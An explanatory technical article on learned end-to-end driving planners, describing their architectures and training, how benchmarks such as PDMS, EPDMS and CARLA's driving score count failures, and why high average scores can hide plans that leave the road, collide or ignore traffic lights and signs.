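# How learned end-to-end driving planners break traffic rules and plan unsafe paths, and why

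## How learned driving planners work and how they are scored

An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns sensor input, mostly camera images, directly into a driving plan for a car, without the hand-written decision rules of conventional self-driving software. Nearly all of these planners learn by copying recorded driving. Many of the newest start from a model pretrained on images and text, and are called vision-language-action models (VLAs) or vision-language planners.

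The best planners now score as high as human drivers on the most widely used test, but some of their plans still lead off the road, into other road users or through red lights. These can both be true because of what a planner produces and what the tests count.

End-to-end driving is older than deep learning. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands. PilotNet (2016) learned from human demonstrations to steer a real car using its front camera. An image of a junction doesn't show whether the car should turn or go straight, so from about 2018 researchers also gave the networks a navigation command. Most planners now output a trajectory instead of a steering angle. The trajectory gives the car's planned positions, usually for the next four or five seconds.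 Engineers can check whether it leads to a collision or crosses the road edge before any car drives it, which is hard to do with a steering angle alone.

### From camera images to a moving car

*DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language planner whose basic steps are fairly typical. Its inputs are an image from the front camera, a text prompt, a navigation command (left, straight or right), and the ego state, meaning the car's own speed and acceleration. (Other planners take up to eight cameras and a second or two of past frames.) A vision-language model, fine-tuned beforehand on questions and answers about driving, converts the image and prompt into 2,800 vectors of 1,536 numbers each. A compression module reduces these to 16 vectors of 256 numbers each, and a small network encodes the ego state as one more.

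From this material, a "trajectory head" produces a set of candidate trajectories, each with eight future poses spaced half a second apart, covering four seconds. A "score head" then estimates how well each candidate would do on several criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The planner picks the candidate with the best total score.

A tracking controller turns the planned trajectory into steering and acceleration by comparing where the car is with where the plan puts it. In simulation, this is usually a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which balances accuracy in following the path against control effort. A kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, then computes where the car ends up. These steps repeat ten times per simulated second.

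The car rarely drives a plan to its end. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran planners in a simulator that supplied new images and triggered a new plan every half second. The car therefore drives only the first eighth of a four-second plan before the planner makes another from the car's new position. Any error in that half second carries over into the planner's next input.

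A modular system does the same job in separate stages. Perception software finds vehicles, people and lanes, prediction software forecasts how they will move, planning software picks a path, and a controller follows it. Guan and colleagues argue that each stage has a clear technical aim and that engineers can more or less locate its failures. The system is weakest where one stage passes information to the next. A detector tuned to find objects may miss what matters for planning, and later stages work from a summary that omits information. Hand-written planning is also laborious because engineers have to tune its cost functions by hand, as Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards learning-based planning*.

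In a modular planner, "stop at red" can be a line of code that someone can read and test, whereas an end-to-end planner has the rule only if its network picked it up from examples. An end-to-end planner can still have distinct parts, though. UniAD, an influential planner from 2023, detects objects, tracks them and maps the road inside one network. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end when its parts are trained together to produce the final plan, whatever its internal structure.

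### Regression, action tokens and diffusion

Planners differ most visibly in how they produce the trajectory.

A regression planner outputs the coordinates of its path directly and is trained to match the path that the recorded driver took. This is simple and fast, but it can work poorly when several actions are reasonable. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, for example, one driver waits, another creeps forward and a third goes. A network trained to be close to all three may output an average path that none of them would drive.

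Other planners write the trajectory as action tokens, symbols from a fixed vocabulary of small movements. This suits language models, which can produce a path one token at a time, as they do a sentence. Diffusion planners start with random noise and remove it in steps until a plausible trajectory is left. Different noise gives different trajectories, so the samples can include both waiting and going rather than an average of the two. Some planners score a large fixed set of ready-made trajectories instead of generating one.

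*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the output method matters by changing it on one planner, ReCogDrive-2B, while holding the rest fixed. With diffusion, the planner scored 86.8 out of 100 on PDMS, a measure explained below. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, scored 0.3 points lower, regression 5.9 lower and a discrete vocabulary 13.5 lower. However, AutoVLA, which was designed to use discrete action tokens, scored 89.5 in the same study after its full training, about a point behind the fully trained ReCogDrive-2B. Tokens can therefore work well, and because ReCogDrive-2B was built around diffusion, the swap probably overstates how much they lower the score in a system designed for them.

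### Imitation first, then reinforcement

Training usually begins with imitation learning (IL), which for vision-language planners also goes by the name supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it in its general form. Given N recorded pairs of an observation o and the expert's trajectory y, training adjusts the planner π to make this average as small as possible:

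(1/N) × Σ L(y, π(o))

L measures the mismatch as a distance for coordinates and as cross-entropy for tokens. Cross-entropy penalizes giving the expert's token a low probability. The expert is a human driver or, in simulators, often a rule-based program given the exact position of everything around the car.

That formula has no term for collisions or red lights. Two trajectories can be equally far from the expert's even if only one of them hits a parked car. This is one reason developers add a second stage, most often reinforcement learning (RL), in which the planner tries several plans, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several sampled plans for the same scene. Yang and colleagues also cover preference training on pairs of better and worse plans, distillation from a stronger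 teacher, and methods that leave the planner unchanged and choose among its outputs while driving.

RL often trains planners to maximise the benchmark's own score, PDMS or its successor EPDMS, and this raises the score. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the released RL version of ReCogDrive-2B scored 90.7, against 86.4 for the imitation-only version. Qwen-Drive rose from 88.0 to 90.5, and NoRD, which started much lower, rose from 76.6 to 85.8.

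### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner produces a plan for a recorded moment, and the plan is scored without being carried out. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change its next input, so it has to replan from wherever it has driven. *NuPlan* (2021) split closed-loop tests into two types. In non-reactive tests, the other cars replay their recorded movements and may drive into a test car that has stopped somewhere unexpected. In reactive tests, a driving model controls the other cars, so they can brake.

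The oldest open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. It takes little compute, but a safe path scores worse if it differs from the human's. Most newer benchmarks use some form of simulation instead.

**nuPlan** is built from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with no driving at night or in heavy rain. Planners in its closed-loop simulator normally receive the true positions of other road users and a detailed map, so it tests planning more than perception. Its closed-loop score combines collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort. Karnchanachari and colleagues inferred the state of each traffic light from how traffic moved, not from images of the lights.

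**NAVSIM** (2024) uses real camera images from the same recordings. The planner gives one four-second plan, a simulated car follows it while the other traffic replays its recorded movements, and a program scores the result. The planner cannot revise the plan along the way, so this is an open-loop test by the definition above, though a better one than measuring distance. The benchmark excludes scenes where holding speed and heading was enough to pass. Removing them cut the score of a "constant velocity" baseline, which does exactly that, from 79 to about 22 points. The standard test set, navtest, has about 12,000 samples.

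**Bench2Drive** is fully closed-loop and runs in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-drawn streets. It has 220 routes, five for each of 44 scenario types such as a highway cut-in or a construction site. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one safety-critical situation.

The **Waymo end-to-end dataset**, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), contains 4,021 twenty-second segments of rare events that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. Each segment includes views from eight cameras, a routing command and the car's recent motion. Expert raters scored three possible five-second trajectories in a scene from 0 to 10, and the Rater Feedback Score measures how close a planner comes to the ones they preferred. The Waymo team took this approach partly because they were dissatisfied with PDMS, since time to collision is hard to compute for a flock of birds and putting two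 wheels off the road may be right in an emergency.

### What PDMS counts

The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) is NAVSIM's main measure. It takes its name from a rule-based planner that used the same formula to choose among its own proposals:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. The first two terms are gates that multiply the rest, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero.

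- **NC, no at-fault collision.** This is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Some collisions don't count, for instance when the test car is standing still.
- **DAC, drivable area compliance.** This is 0 if the car leaves the drivable surface and 1 otherwise.
- **EP, ego progress.** The distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover in the same scene.
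- **TTC, time to collision.** This starts at 1 and drops to 0 if, at any moment in the four seconds, the car would hit something too soon by holding its speed and heading.
- **C, comfort.** Whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits.

Suppose a planner makes 80% of the possible progress and does everything else perfectly. The bracket is 5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2 = 11, so the score is 11/12, or 0.917. If the same plan leaves the drivable area, DAC is 0 and so is the score. Too small a time margin lowers the score less, and a plan that is perfect except for a TTC score of 0 still gets 7/12, or 0.583.

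*NAVSIM* lists traffic lights and stop signs among the rules that PDMS does not check. A plan that runs a red light and hits nobody within four seconds can therefore get full marks.

### What EPDMS adds

The Extended PDMS (EPDMS) came with the benchmark's second version, NAVSIM-v2. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes it out in the same style, here with the now usual abbreviations:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

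| Term | What it checks | Role in PDMS | Role in EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | At-fault collisions | Gate | Gate |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | Gate | Gate |
| DDC | Driving in the legal direction | None | Gate |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | None | Gate |
| EP | Progress along the route | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| TTC | Time margin to a collision | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| LK | Keeping to the lane | None | Weight 2 |
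| C / HC | Comfort; in EPDMS "history comfort" | Weight 2 | Weight 2 |
| EC | "Extended comfort", a further smoothness check | None | Weight 2 |

A planner that runs a red light now scores zero. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced an exception that waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising a planner for briefly crossing into the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle, or for labelling errors, which may come partly from inferred traffic-light states. Cao and colleagues concede that the exception could also hide real failures, since human drivers are not always a good standard.

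NAVSIM-v2 also tests in two stages. The first works much as before, except that the other vehicles now react. For the second, Cao and colleagues rendered artificial camera views in advance, from positions around where the human driver was four seconds later. The planner must also plan from each of these views. Views closest to where its first plan would have taken the car get the most weight, and the final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage.

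Two-stage results look very low because they multiply two imperfect scores. They are also easy to confuse with single-stage results, which are also reported as EPDMS. DrivoR, one of the strongest planners, gets an EPDMS of 89.3 when Zhu and colleagues rescore its single-stage plans on navtest, and 54.5 on navhard, the official two-stage set of difficult scenes. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting EPDMS on navtest because of this confusion. *DriveFuture* (2026) also separates scores computed before and after a correction to the human-driver exception, and both kinds have been published.

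### The CARLA driving score

Bench2Drive uses CARLA's driving score. For each route it is

route completion × penalty × penalty × …

with one penalty factor for every infraction, and the reported figure is the average over all routes. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for anything else, and 0.70 each for running a red light, failing to give way, driving too slowly or running out of time. Distance driven off the road does not count as completed. A planner that finishes a route but runs one red light gets 70. If it also hits a car, it gets 70 × 0.60 = 42.

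Running the same red light therefore has no effect on PDMS, reduces EPDMS to zero, and takes 30% off the route's score in CARLA. Bench2Drive's second measure, the success rate, is stricter than its first. According to *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a route counts as a success only if the car completes it with no infraction other than driving too slowly.

A closed-loop score also depends partly on the controller. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes ignores the planner's steering and aims at the next point on the route instead. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, switched this off on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of VAD, another planner, hardly changed (52.4 to 52.5). A dummy planner that ignored its cameras and followed the route at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.6 with the default controller.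 Ten routes is a small sample, but a drop as large as UniAD's is hard to attribute to chance.

### Where the best planners stand in late 2026

In the latest comparison in nuPlan's simulator, PDM-Closed, which uses hand-written rules, still scored slightly higher than the learned planners. It scored above 92 with both non-reactive and reactive traffic. The best learned planner, *CaRL* (2025), was trained by reinforcement learning and scored 91.3 with non-reactive traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic.

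On Bench2Drive, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a driving score of 86.97 and a success rate of 71.97% for its planner. More than a quarter of the routes therefore end in failure or with an infraction, even though they are in towns that appear in the planner's training data. The rule-based expert that supplied that data has a driving score of 97.02. The vision-language planners that Fu and colleagues ran on the benchmark have lower published driving scores, between 74 and 78.

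On the navhard leaderboard that Cao and colleagues captured in March 2026, DrivoR scored 54.5 and PDM-Closed, which gets the true positions of everything around it, scored 56.6. Xing and colleagues report a score of 47.0 for DriveVLA-M0.

Scores on navtest are much higher. DriveVLA-M0 has a PDMS of 94.1. Zhu and colleagues measured 94.8 for DrivoR and 94.9 for TOAD, which adds a trajectory search to DrivoR. Fu and colleagues evaluated a smaller group of mostly vision-language planners with one common procedure. Their own DriveBase+ scored highest at 91.27, just ahead of ReCogDrive-8B at 90.91. Differences this small are hard to interpret because some papers let a planner submit several plans and count only the one that scores best against the true outcome. With six plans, this alone adds 0.9 to 1.3 points.

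Human drivers score 94.8 on navtest, the same as DrivoR. They lose almost all of their missing points on progress, where they average 87.5 measured against the rule-based planner's pace. They score a perfect 100 on collisions and staying on the road, which is almost guaranteed because the benchmark's builders left out every scene in which the human scored below 80. A planner that always made full progress but drove off the road in one scene out of twenty would have about the same total score, 95.

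## How a high average score hides dangerous plans

A plan can fail in six main ways, including driving off the road, and PDMS deducts very different amounts for them.

- **Leaving the drivable area.** The plan takes the car onto a sidewalk, a verge or a solid divider. The check covers the car's whole footprint, as *SV-WAM* (2026) specifies, so one corner over the edge is enough. The scene scores zero.
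- **Collision.** The car hits another road user (zero) or a static object (half marks) through its own fault.
- **Wrong direction or wrong route.** The car drives against the traffic, or goes straight on when the navigation command was to turn right. PDMS has no term for either. A missed turn costs progress, which is worth at most 42 points out of 100.
- **Disobeying a light or sign.** This costs nothing in PDMS, and even EPDMS has no term for signs.
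- **Stalling.** The car stops, or never sets off, although the way is clear. A plan to stay put loses its progress points and can still get 58.
- **Abrupt braking.** Braking beyond the comfort limits costs at most 17 points. If the car brakes to a halt for no reason and another car then runs into it, the collision doesn't count.

The two gates improved on measuring a plan's distance from the human's path. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from the group behind NAVSIM, points out that a plan that only changes speed within its lane can do worse by that measure than one that swerves off the road. Under PDMS the swerve gets a zero, but that zero is then averaged with the scores from more than 12,000 other scenes.

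### The zeros behind a score of 88.1

Few papers report how many scenes score zero. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) does so for DiffusionDrive, a planner that refines a handful of typical paths in two denoising steps. DiffusionDrive's average PDMS on navtest is 88.1, but it scored zero on 653 of the 12,146 scenes, and in 448 of those its plan left the drivable area.

The zeros make up 5.4% of the scenes, so the other 94.6% must average 88.1 / 0.946, or about 93, which is close to the human driver's 94.8. DiffusionDrive therefore drives most scenes nearly as well as a person and fails completely in about one out of nineteen. A planner that scored 88 in every scene would have the same average and be much safer.

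The remaining 205 zeros must be collisions, because a plan that stays on the road and hits nobody keeps at least its comfort points, and DiffusionDrive has full marks for comfort. The planner's published subscores roughly fit these counts. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 96.2 for staying on the drivable area and 98.2 for avoiding collisions, which would mean about 460 scenes where the plan leaves the road and 220 where it causes a collision. Sural and Rajkumar also name driving in the wrong direction as a cause of a zero. The PDMS formula doesn't set the score to zero for that, so any such plan that scored zero presumably also left the road or hit something.

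Some individual plans are alarming. One runs through crossing pedestrians, and another passes too close to an oncoming vehicle and collides with it. Sural and Rajkumar say that simple rule-based planners can easily avoid such failures. This seems right for staying on the road, at least if the planner has a map, but less so for avoiding collisions. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that in the first stage of navhard, the rule-based PDM-Closed scores 98.8 for staying on the drivable area but only 94.4 for avoiding collisions, even though it has a perfect view of the traffic.

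The average also rises only a little when a planner gets far fewer zeros. DriveSafer's safety checks cut DiffusionDrive's zeros from 653 to 340, which raised its PDMS by 2.2 points, about as much as papers often report for a change of architecture.

Newer planners fail less often, but they still fail. *FPD-Drive* (2026) lists a version of DrivoR with a PDMS of 93.7, a collision score of 99.0 and a drivable-area score of 98.9. Those two subscores imply that between about 130 and 255 plans scored zero, depending on how many both left the road and hit someone. *DriveZero* reports an end-to-end planner that beats the human average on navtest with both subscores "above 99". Its lead comes from progress, where it scores 92.5, five points more than the human. Those five points add about 2.1 points to its PDMS, enough to offset complete failure in roughly 2% of scenes.

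Subscores can mislead in the same way. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) lists DiffusionDrive's EPDMS subscores on navtest as 99.8 for traffic lights, 99.4 for driving direction and 95.9 for the drivable area. The traffic-light score is an average over all scenes, including the many in which the car faces no red light, so it isn't the share of red lights at which the planner stops.

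### Are the zeros artefacts of a hard gate?

A gate gives the same zero to a plan that puts a tire five centimetres over the edge as to one that puts the car in a ditch. Some of the 653 zeros might therefore be for harmless plans that barely crossed the edge.

Fu and colleagues sampled six plans per scene from their planner DriveBase+ and compared the best with the worst. For one training run, the best and worst plans in 1.18% of the scenes stayed within 1 metre of each other, but their scores differed by at least 50 points. The maps are also imperfect. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded human drives on Odyssey, a simulator built from real driving logs. In 12 turns the human driver left the mapped drivable area, always by less than 0.8 metres. It is unlikely that all of these drivers really ran off the road.

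Still, 1-metre differences seem too few to explain the tally. On navtest, 1.18% is about 143 scenes. If DiffusionDrive had the same share and scored zero in all of them, they would account for 22% of its zeros. The comparison is rough because DriveBase+ is a better planner and because the 1.18% would leave out a scene in which all six plans clip the edge by a few centimetres. Map errors should matter less on navtest than on Odyssey because navtest's builders removed the scenes in which the human scored badly.

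A planning error of one metre, about half the width of a car, can cause the car to hit a cyclist it would otherwise have passed. Sural and Rajkumar similarly note that a slight change of heading or speed, which moves the end of a four-second plan by perhaps a metre, can make an unsafe plan safe.

The tally also omits plans that run a red light without hitting anyone, and plans that hit a static object and get half marks. So the count of 653 probably includes some harmless plans and misses some dangerous ones, and it's hard to say which group is larger without looking at the scenes.

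### Choosing the best of six plans

Some papers count only the best of several sampled plans. A planner in a car can't choose this way, because it would need to know in advance what will happen in the next four seconds.

Scoring only the best of six plans hides the scenes in which a planner is unreliable. Suppose that in some scene half of a planner's plans leave the road and score 0, and the other half score 93. A single plan then scores 46.5 on average. The chance that all six plans leave the road is only 1 in 64, so the best of six averages 91.5. The planner would drive off the road about half the time in this scene, but its reported score would be only 1.5 points lower than if it never did.

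Fu and colleagues measured the effect by running released or newly trained models six times each on all of navtest:

| Planner | Largest difference between single runs | Gain from taking the best of six |
|---|---|---|
| DriveBase | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| WAM-Flow | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| AutoVLA | 0.06 | 0.15 |

AutoVLA gains little because its default settings make it output nearly the same action tokens every time. More varied sampling can produce a far larger gain, and AutoVLA's own paper reports 3.00 points. Only 0.83 points separate the best and fifth-best earlier planners in the study, so taking the best of six could move a planner from fifth place to first.

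Much of the gain comes from the gates. DriveBase+ gains 1.16 points, and 42% of that comes from the 1.18% of scenes where the plans are nearly identical but the scores are very different. Those scenes gain an average of about 40 points each.

### Similar scores from different failures

Two planners with the same score may need different repairs. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona et al., 2025) used CARLA to test eight planners from different research communities under one closed-loop scoring system. The tests included short single scenarios, such as leaving a parking space, and whole routes through several towns.

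In this version of CARLA's driving score, the penalty factor is 1 / (1 + Σ c × n), where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is that type's weight, so a drive with no infractions has a factor of 1.

| Test | Planner | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scenarios | MTR+MPC | 30.4 | 68.5 | 0.46 |
| Single scenarios | Diffusion-Planner | 29.8 | 54.9 | 0.53 |
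| Whole routes | MTR+MPC | 20.4 | 89.8 | 0.20 |
| Whole routes | TCP | 21.9 | 48.4 | 0.44 |

MTR+MPC combines a network that predicts traffic with an optimizer that computes the steering and acceleration. TCP drives end to end from a front camera. On whole routes, MTR+MPC covers almost twice as much of the distance as TCP, so it is less likely to leave its passengers stranded. But it commits so many infractions that it scores slightly lower, and it is more likely to endanger other people. Atasever and colleagues attribute the infractions to the optimizer, which follows its waypoints closely but doesn't encode all the traffic rules.

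The contrast is even sharper in the parking scenario, where MTR+MPC always completes the route, with a penalty factor of 0.11, while Diffusion-Planner completes 1.5% of it.

Averages over different tests also hide failures. TransFuser++ (TF++), the best of the planners that drive from sensors, has a whole-route score of 53.6. This is the mean of its scores on four sets of routes, which range from 90.2 on the short routes in one town to 2.5 on a set of long routes with dense traffic. Atasever and colleagues had to adapt TF++ to a newer version of CARLA, so a technical fault could partly explain the 2.5. None of the eight planners averaged more than 36 on obstacles in the lane, such as roadworks, parked cars and opening doors.

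These results are better evidence about the scores than about end-to-end planners in general. Only TF++, TCP and a third planner, InterFuser, drive from sensor data, while the others receive a map and the true positions of other road users. Diffusion-Planner was also at a disadvantage because it came from nuPlan and was not retrained for CARLA.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern among vision-language planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. AutoVLA and Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 each passed 41.9% of the turns. AutoVLA left the road in 43% of the turns and never stalled, while Alpamayo 1.5 left the road in 17% and stalled in 30%.

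The average score can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) tested a way of choosing among eight candidate plans from Alpamayo 1.5, using 100 scenes in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim. The average score rose with both camera set-ups and the car left the road less often, but collisions became slightly more frequent.

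### Twenty-eight kinds of safety-critical event

Most scenes in a large benchmark are easy to plan for, even after its builders have removed the easiest ones. Another way to find dangerous plans is to test planners only at moments when something is about to go wrong.

Bao, Ruan and colleagues did this in *NavSafe-∞* (2026), a closed-loop benchmark with photorealistic images. Its 280 scenarios are derived from real driving logs and cover 28 kinds of event. The event categories come from RoadSafe365, a collection of 36,196 dashcam and surveillance clips. *Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (2026) aligned these categories with official safety standards.

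Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of the cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Planners with better open-loop scores did not reliably do better in these events. The rule-based result suggests that most of the events are survivable. However, perception may explain part of the 19-point gap, because rule-based planners in comparisons like this often get the true positions of other road users, while a camera-based planner has to find them in the images.

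Other learned planners do much worse than the best one. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* reports that the imitation-only version of ReCogDrive succeeds in 29.4% of the scenarios, despite its PDMS of 86.4 on navtest.

An earlier test produced an even larger contrast. Its scenarios, modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, put a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the planner's way. Gao and colleagues cite collision rates of 89% for UniAD and 93% for VAD. On navtest, a version of UniAD trained for that benchmark scores 97.8 for avoiding collisions. The gap is probably mainly because a car on navtest seldom has to do anything unusual to avoid a crash, though the two versions of UniAD were also trained differently and the earlier test's scenarios are deliberately severe.

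## Breaking the rules set by traffic lights, signs and right of way

A planner can learn to avoid a parked van from the shape of the scene, because the van physically blocks the road. But at a red light, the junction may be empty, and the only reason to stop may be the colour of a lamp that fills a few pixels of the camera image.

To obey a traffic light, a planner has to detect it, link it to the car's lane, keep its state in memory for as long as it applies, and change the plan in response. Planners can fail at any of these steps, and a better detector helps only with the first.

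### From seeing a light to changing the plan

*Towards Efficient and Robust Embodied Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, 2026), part of a project for Louisiana's transport department, tested whether AI systems can turn a picture of a traffic light into the right decision. The test used 240 images, 40 each from US streets, Chinese streets, three CARLA towns and an indoor track with a toy traffic light. The right answer was "stop" for red, "go" for green and "caution" for yellow. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from 2024, got 193 right without any training for the task. A small detector followed by a colour classifier, both trained on images from one CARLA town, got 78 right. They got all 40 from that town and none from the Chinese streets or a second CARLA town.

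Those zeros probably understate the system's performance. It fell back on "caution" when it found no light, which should have been correct for yellow lights, so Wang apparently gave no credit for fallback answers. GPT-4o is too slow. It needed 3.3 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 45 metres in that time.

A detector trained on more varied images transfers much better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained one on OpenLane-V2, a set of real street images with labels for lights, signs and lanes, and tested it on 100 NAVSIM frames that they had labelled by hand. It found 91.5% of the 1,126 lights and signs, and 91.8% of its detections were correct. Most of the errors involved small or distant objects. Errors at a distance matter because a fast car has to start braking while the light is still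 far away.

Linking a light to a lane matters because a large junction has many lights, and most of them govern other lanes. Zhang and colleagues showed this by adding simple stopping rules to VAD, a camera-based planner, and testing it on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives:

| Planner | Distance from the human's path after 3 s (m) | Collision rate within 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 1.05 | 0.41 |
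| VAD, stopping for any red light within 30 m | 1.43 | 0.76 |
| VAD, stopping only for red lights that govern its lane | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| VAD, trained with lights, signs and lane links | 0.92 | 0.26 |

Stopping for every red light, including those that didn't apply to the car, nearly doubled the collision rate, presumably because a car that stops at its own green light blocks the recorded traffic behind it. So a planner can detect every light correctly and still become more dangerous by reacting to lights meant for other traffic.

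Memory matters most for signs, because a speed limit applies long after the sign has left the camera's view. Many planners receive at most the last second or two of images, so ten seconds after the car passes a sign, they have no record of the limit unless a map or some stored state supplies it. Memory also matters for lights. Zhang and colleagues concede that their method uses a light's current colour and doesn't track how it changes, so it can't distinguish a light that has just turned yellow from one about to turn red.

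Even a planner that has the right information may not act on it. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, trained a vision-language planner to report the state of the traffic light alongside its trajectory. In 95% of cases, its reports agreed with separate perception software on whether there was a relevant light, and in 94% they agreed on the colour. Yet its plans crossed the stop line in 6.8% of the red-light cases where the human driver stayed behind it. Misread colours may explain some of these, but Sudhakar and colleagues note that the part of the network that draws the path may not use the reports, even when they are accurate. Knowing the rules in words is another separate ability, which *DriveCombo* (2026) tests with questions about several rules at once.

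### TrafficSignBench

The broadest test of sign compliance is *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026), a closed-loop benchmark. It covers 34 signs from the Russian traffic code, each with a program that detects violations. It leaves out warning signs, which don't require a specific action. Most of the 34 signs have equivalents in other countries, from 84% in France to 100% in Turkey.

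Some of the signs work together or have the same legal effect, so the 34 signs give 29 types of scenario, in four groups:

- **Priority** (6 types): giving way at junctions, roundabouts and crosswalks.
- **Speed** (4 types): keeping to maximum and minimum limits.
- **Obstacles** (8 types): detours, blocked roads, and lanes reserved for buses or bicycles.
- **Routing** (11 types): no-entry signs, banned turns, compulsory directions and one-way streets.

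Smirnova and colleagues placed the signs on road layouts from real maps of Moscow. Each of the 29 scenario types has 20 test maps with 10 variants of each, which gives 5,800 test scenes. Another 23,200 scenes, on other maps, are for training. The team designed the scenes so that a planner can't pass by luck. In the routing scenes, the forbidden road is the shorter way to the destination. In the priority scenes, a line of cars sets off on the main road just as the test car arrives.

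A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The second condition is needed because a car that never moves breaks almost no rules. The final score is the pass rate averaged over the 29 types, so every type counts equally.

The 17 planners tested were eight standard planners, the same eight with hand-written rules that forced them to obey the sign, and a fine-tuned version of PlanT-2, which learned by imitation.

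| Planner | Arrived (%) | Priority (%) | Speed (%) | Obstacles (%) | Routing (%) | Overall pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 73.7 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| PPO | 67.9 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| PlanT-2 | 56.1 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Best car-following model | 51.8 | 17.4 | 34.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 74.8 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |
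| CaRL with hand-written sign rules | 81.3 | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |

The standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the scenes. CaRL, the best learned planner in nuPlan's simulator, came last. It usually reached the destination, but nearly always by breaking the rule the scene was testing.

The standard planners got these low scores without receiving the signs as input, so the scores can't show whether a planner that sees a sign would obey it. These planners get a map and a list of road users instead of camera images, and the list doesn't include no-entry signs. Also, only three of the eight are learned. The other five are versions of one hand-written car-following formula.

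The fine-tuned PlanT-2 gives better evidence. To train it, Smirnova and colleagues ran the eight rule-constrained planners on the training scenes and saved at most two of the best compliant drives from each scene, 36,828 in total. They also added the signs to PlanT-2's input as objects, along with a stored record of the sign in force, which solves the memory problem. These additions made the network only 0.4% larger. The pass rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%.

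That change added both new input and new training examples, so Smirnova and colleagues then removed the input alone. They ran the fine-tuned planner on 580 of the test scenes with the signs still by the road but presented as unidentified objects, and the pass rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. The planner had therefore learned to use the signs, not just to drive more carefully. However, the training and test scenes come from the same scenario generator. A planner trained on no-entry signs on 80 maps might do much worse when the sign appears in an unfamiliar kind of situation, or when two rules apply at once, which the benchmark doesn't test systematically.

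Most of the remaining failures are in navigation. The fine-tuned planner obeyed the sign but didn't arrive in 1,430 of the 5,800 scenes (24.7%), and it broke the rule in only 198 (3.4%). For one compulsory-direction sign, it always complied but passed only 36% of scenes, because the car often crashed or left the road on difficult layouts. The true violation rate may be higher than 3.4%, because the same planner complied in only 90.3% of the 580 scenes in the sign-removal test when the signs were left in place. Smirnova and colleagues don't explain the difference.

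### Signs that are in the image but not in the training labels

A camera-based planner receives signs as pixels, but it may never learn in training that those pixels matter. Zhang and colleagues found lights or signs in 59% of nuScenes training scenes and 65% of navtest scenes, but most public datasets don't label their locations. Developers usually train a planner's perception on vehicles, pedestrians and road layout, because those are the labels they have.

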